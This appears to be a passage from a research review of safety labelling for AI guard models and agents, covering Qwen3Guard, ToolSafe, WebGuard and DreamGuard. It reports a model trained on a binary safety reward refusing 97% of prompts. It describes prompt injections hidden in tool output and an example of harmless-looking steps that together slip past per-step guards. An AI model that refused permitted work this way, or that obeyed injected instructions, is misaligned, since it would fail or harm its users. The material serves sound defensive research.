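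*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparison forces the cost model to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. That is true, but the higher cost can still be below zero, and the objection leaves out the two label terms that push it in that direction. The paper proposes instead a plain classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels. If its output runs from 0 to 1, it at least prevents safe responses from cancelling harmful ones. But when Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw scores as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined loss.

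After three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful had fallen from 53% to 2.5%. Researchers had also added new attack prompts in the later rounds, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the loss function. Agreement between crowdworkers was modest, at 67% for safety and 69% for helpfulness, and only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

### A middle class for disputed content

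Guard models are classifiers that check users' prompts and chatbots' responses. Many use only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) adds "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy.

Few training examples had the "controversial" label, so the team used disagreement between models to add more. They split the data in half and trained two kinds of model on the first half, one strict and one permissive, by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. A larger share of safe examples makes a model more permissive, although the report reverses the two mixtures at one point, presumably by mistake. Both kinds of model then labelled the second half, and the team marked an item "controversial" if the strict and permissive models disagreed about it. They then repeated the process with the halves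 swapped.

The middle class therefore contains items near the models' decision boundary. People may well disagree about many of these items, as they did about the DICES conversations, but the procedure doesn't check whether they do. A text could get the same label just because it is hard for the models to classify.

The table gives F1 scores for the medium-sized Qwen3Guard model. F1 is high only if a guard catches most unsafe items and raises few false alarms.

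| Test set | No middle class | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| Safe RLHF, responses | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |

No single treatment of the middle class works best on every test set, because the test sets follow different policies. The middle class lets a company choose its own policy without retraining the guard. It also raises the headline figures, which use the better treatment for each test set. On English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model averages 90.0 with this choice, against 87.0 for the best competitor, but about 86 if either treatment is fixed in advance. On English responses, it stays ahead even with a fixed treatment.

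The team also used the guard as a reward. In the first version, a response received a reward of 1 if the guard classified it as safe and 0 otherwise, so a refusal scored as high as a helpful safe answer. The language model soon refused 97% of the test prompts, up from 13%. Most of those prompts were harmful, so many refusals were reasonable. But the team considered this a failure because a good answer can be safe without being a flat refusal.

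In the second version, an unsafe response received a reward of −10 or less, a refusal received −5 or less, and any other response received its score from a helpfulness model. Refusals fell to 5%. One automatic judge rated 98% of the responses safe, up from 65% before training, and a stricter one rated 87% safe, up from 48%. This version uses fixed constants, as ReQueST did, but the penalty constant for harmless inaction is now half the one for danger.

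### Safety labels for an agent's actions

When an AI agent can spend money or delete files, a guard has to judge each action before it takes effect. In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low risk or high risk. Adding an item to a cart is low risk because the user can easily undo it, and sending an email is high risk. Three reviewers checked the labels. Training a small model on these labels raised its accuracy from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. The user decides whether the agent should pause for low-risk actions as well as high-risk ones. Zheng and colleagues say the guard isn't reliable enough for high-stakes use.

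People did less of the labelling for Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*. They gave each tool call 0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial or 1 for unsafe, and the source of the label varied:

- In one part of the data, experts identified harmful tools. Under a malicious request, a call to such a tool got 1 and every other call got 0.5.
- In another, the labels followed an existing division of attack tools into aggressive and non-aggressive ones.
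- In a third, GPT-4o worked out which tools served an attacker's goal, and a rule did the rest.
- In the last, three models voted on the labels for malicious requests, and human checks agreed with the labels about 90% of the time.

Much of this is labelling by rule, so a guard can score well by learning the rules. The middle label also means something different from one project to the next:

| Source | Middle label | Typical meaning |
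|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | neutral | correct, but no progress |
| Qwen Team | controversial | harmful under some policies |
| Zheng and colleagues | low | minor and reversible consequences |
| Mou and colleagues | 0.5 | harmless in itself, but part of a malicious task |

A team that merged these datasets would be teaching its classifier four different things under one label.

In other projects, people check labels that a model has proposed. For *DreamGuard* (2026), GPT-5.1 suggested which step in a run was the first hazardous one when the existing data had no reliable step labels. Two people then reviewed each suggestion independently, and a further review settled disagreements. This saves work, but people who see a suggested answer may be inclined to accept it.

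*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because people labelled whole runs independently. Two annotators agreed on 128 of 160 runs, or 80%. GPT-5.4 matched individual annotators 78% of the time and matched 85% of the verdicts on which both agreed. A model can apparently replace one annotator with little loss of agreement, though the runs on which people disagree remain unresolved.

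Adding middle classes does not necessarily cause more confusion. In *Guarding with Judgment*, when both annotators chose one of the two middle responses, "warn" or "review", they chose the same one 91% of the time. Only 518 of the 4,032 disagreements were between "warn" and "review". In the rest, at least one annotator had chosen "allow" or "refuse", so deciding whether a case belonged in the middle was harder than choosing between the two middle responses.

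### A filter or a reward?

Most of these step labels are used to train a filter, or guard, without changing the agent. Mou and colleagues use reinforcement learning, but only to train the guard. The guard loses a third of a point for each wrong answer about the request, whether there is an attack, or whether the action is safe. During use, the guard gives its explanation to the agent, which can then choose a different action.

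They tested this on tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool returns. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Guard stops the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Guard explains and the agent continues | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Explaining was almost as safe as stopping and still let the agent finish its work. When the agent was a smaller model, it completed about the same share of tasks as it did without a guard.

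The share of unsafe calls the guard catches still depends on how the system treats its middle rating, 0.5. This test had no controversial cases, so every call was either safe or unsafe. The guard caught 89% of unsafe calls if 0.5 counted as a warning and 53% if it didn't, because it had given more than a third of them that rating.

A guard can also flag too many safe actions as unsafe. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that, after its first stage of training on generated examples, was much less accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones. The second stage automatically gives more weight to whichever class the guard is less accurate on.

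When safety judgements do train the agent, they usually cover the whole run. *RUBAS* (2026) scores complete runs on the choice of tools, the inputs to them, the final response and helpfulness. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compares whole runs, so an unsafe tool call can lower the reward even if the final answer looks fine. *StepSafe* (2026) criticises GRPO, a common training algorithm, for giving every token in a run the same credit. RLSF also applies one label to many steps, but it relies on the same step appearing in other segments, and long pieces of text rarely repeat exactly.

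### Where the parallel with clips fails

The same action by a language model can be harmless or harmful depending on the request, whereas a car on the grass is off the road whatever the driver intended. In the data from Mou and colleagues, a call to an image generator gets 0 when the user wants an educational video about nature. A call that makes a video of two politicians talking gets 0.5 because the user plans to present it as real, and the call that posts the video gets 1. If the user had not revealed that plan, the call that made the video would have looked like ordinary video production.

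Whether an action is safe also depends on the surroundings. *AURA-Eval* describes an agent told to shut down a computer at midnight. If a video editor is running, the user may lose some work, but if the computer runs an intensive-care monitor, a patient could die. The researchers changed such details one at a time and let the agents respond again. When they removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, agents acted unsafely in 52% of the cases they had previously handled safely. Changing one line of an agent's instructions may reverse a label, so researchers can't assume the label still holds, as they can after recolouring the grass in a labelled frame.

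Labellers also can't always see an action's consequences safely, as they can in ReQueST's simulated clips. WebGuard's annotators worked on live websites and sometimes had to carry out an action when they couldn't otherwise tell how risky it was.

The strict rule for segments assumes that an unsafe run contains at least one unsafe step. That assumption can fail for an agent. Suppose an agent looks up where a woman works, when she goes to the gym and which street she lives on, then puts the answers in one file for a stalker. Each search could be innocent, and a guard that gives each of the four steps a 99% chance of being safe will let them all through. Multiplying the four probabilities still gives the whole run a 96% chance of being safe.

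*DreamGuard* defines the first hazardous step as the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary on its own. In the stalker's case there may be no such action before the last one, and by then the agent has already found the address. If the record doesn't support a reliable choice of step, *DreamGuard* keeps only the label for the whole run and excludes the run from its timing tests. This avoids inventing a step label, but those tests therefore miss some of the cases in which it is hardest to know when to intervene.
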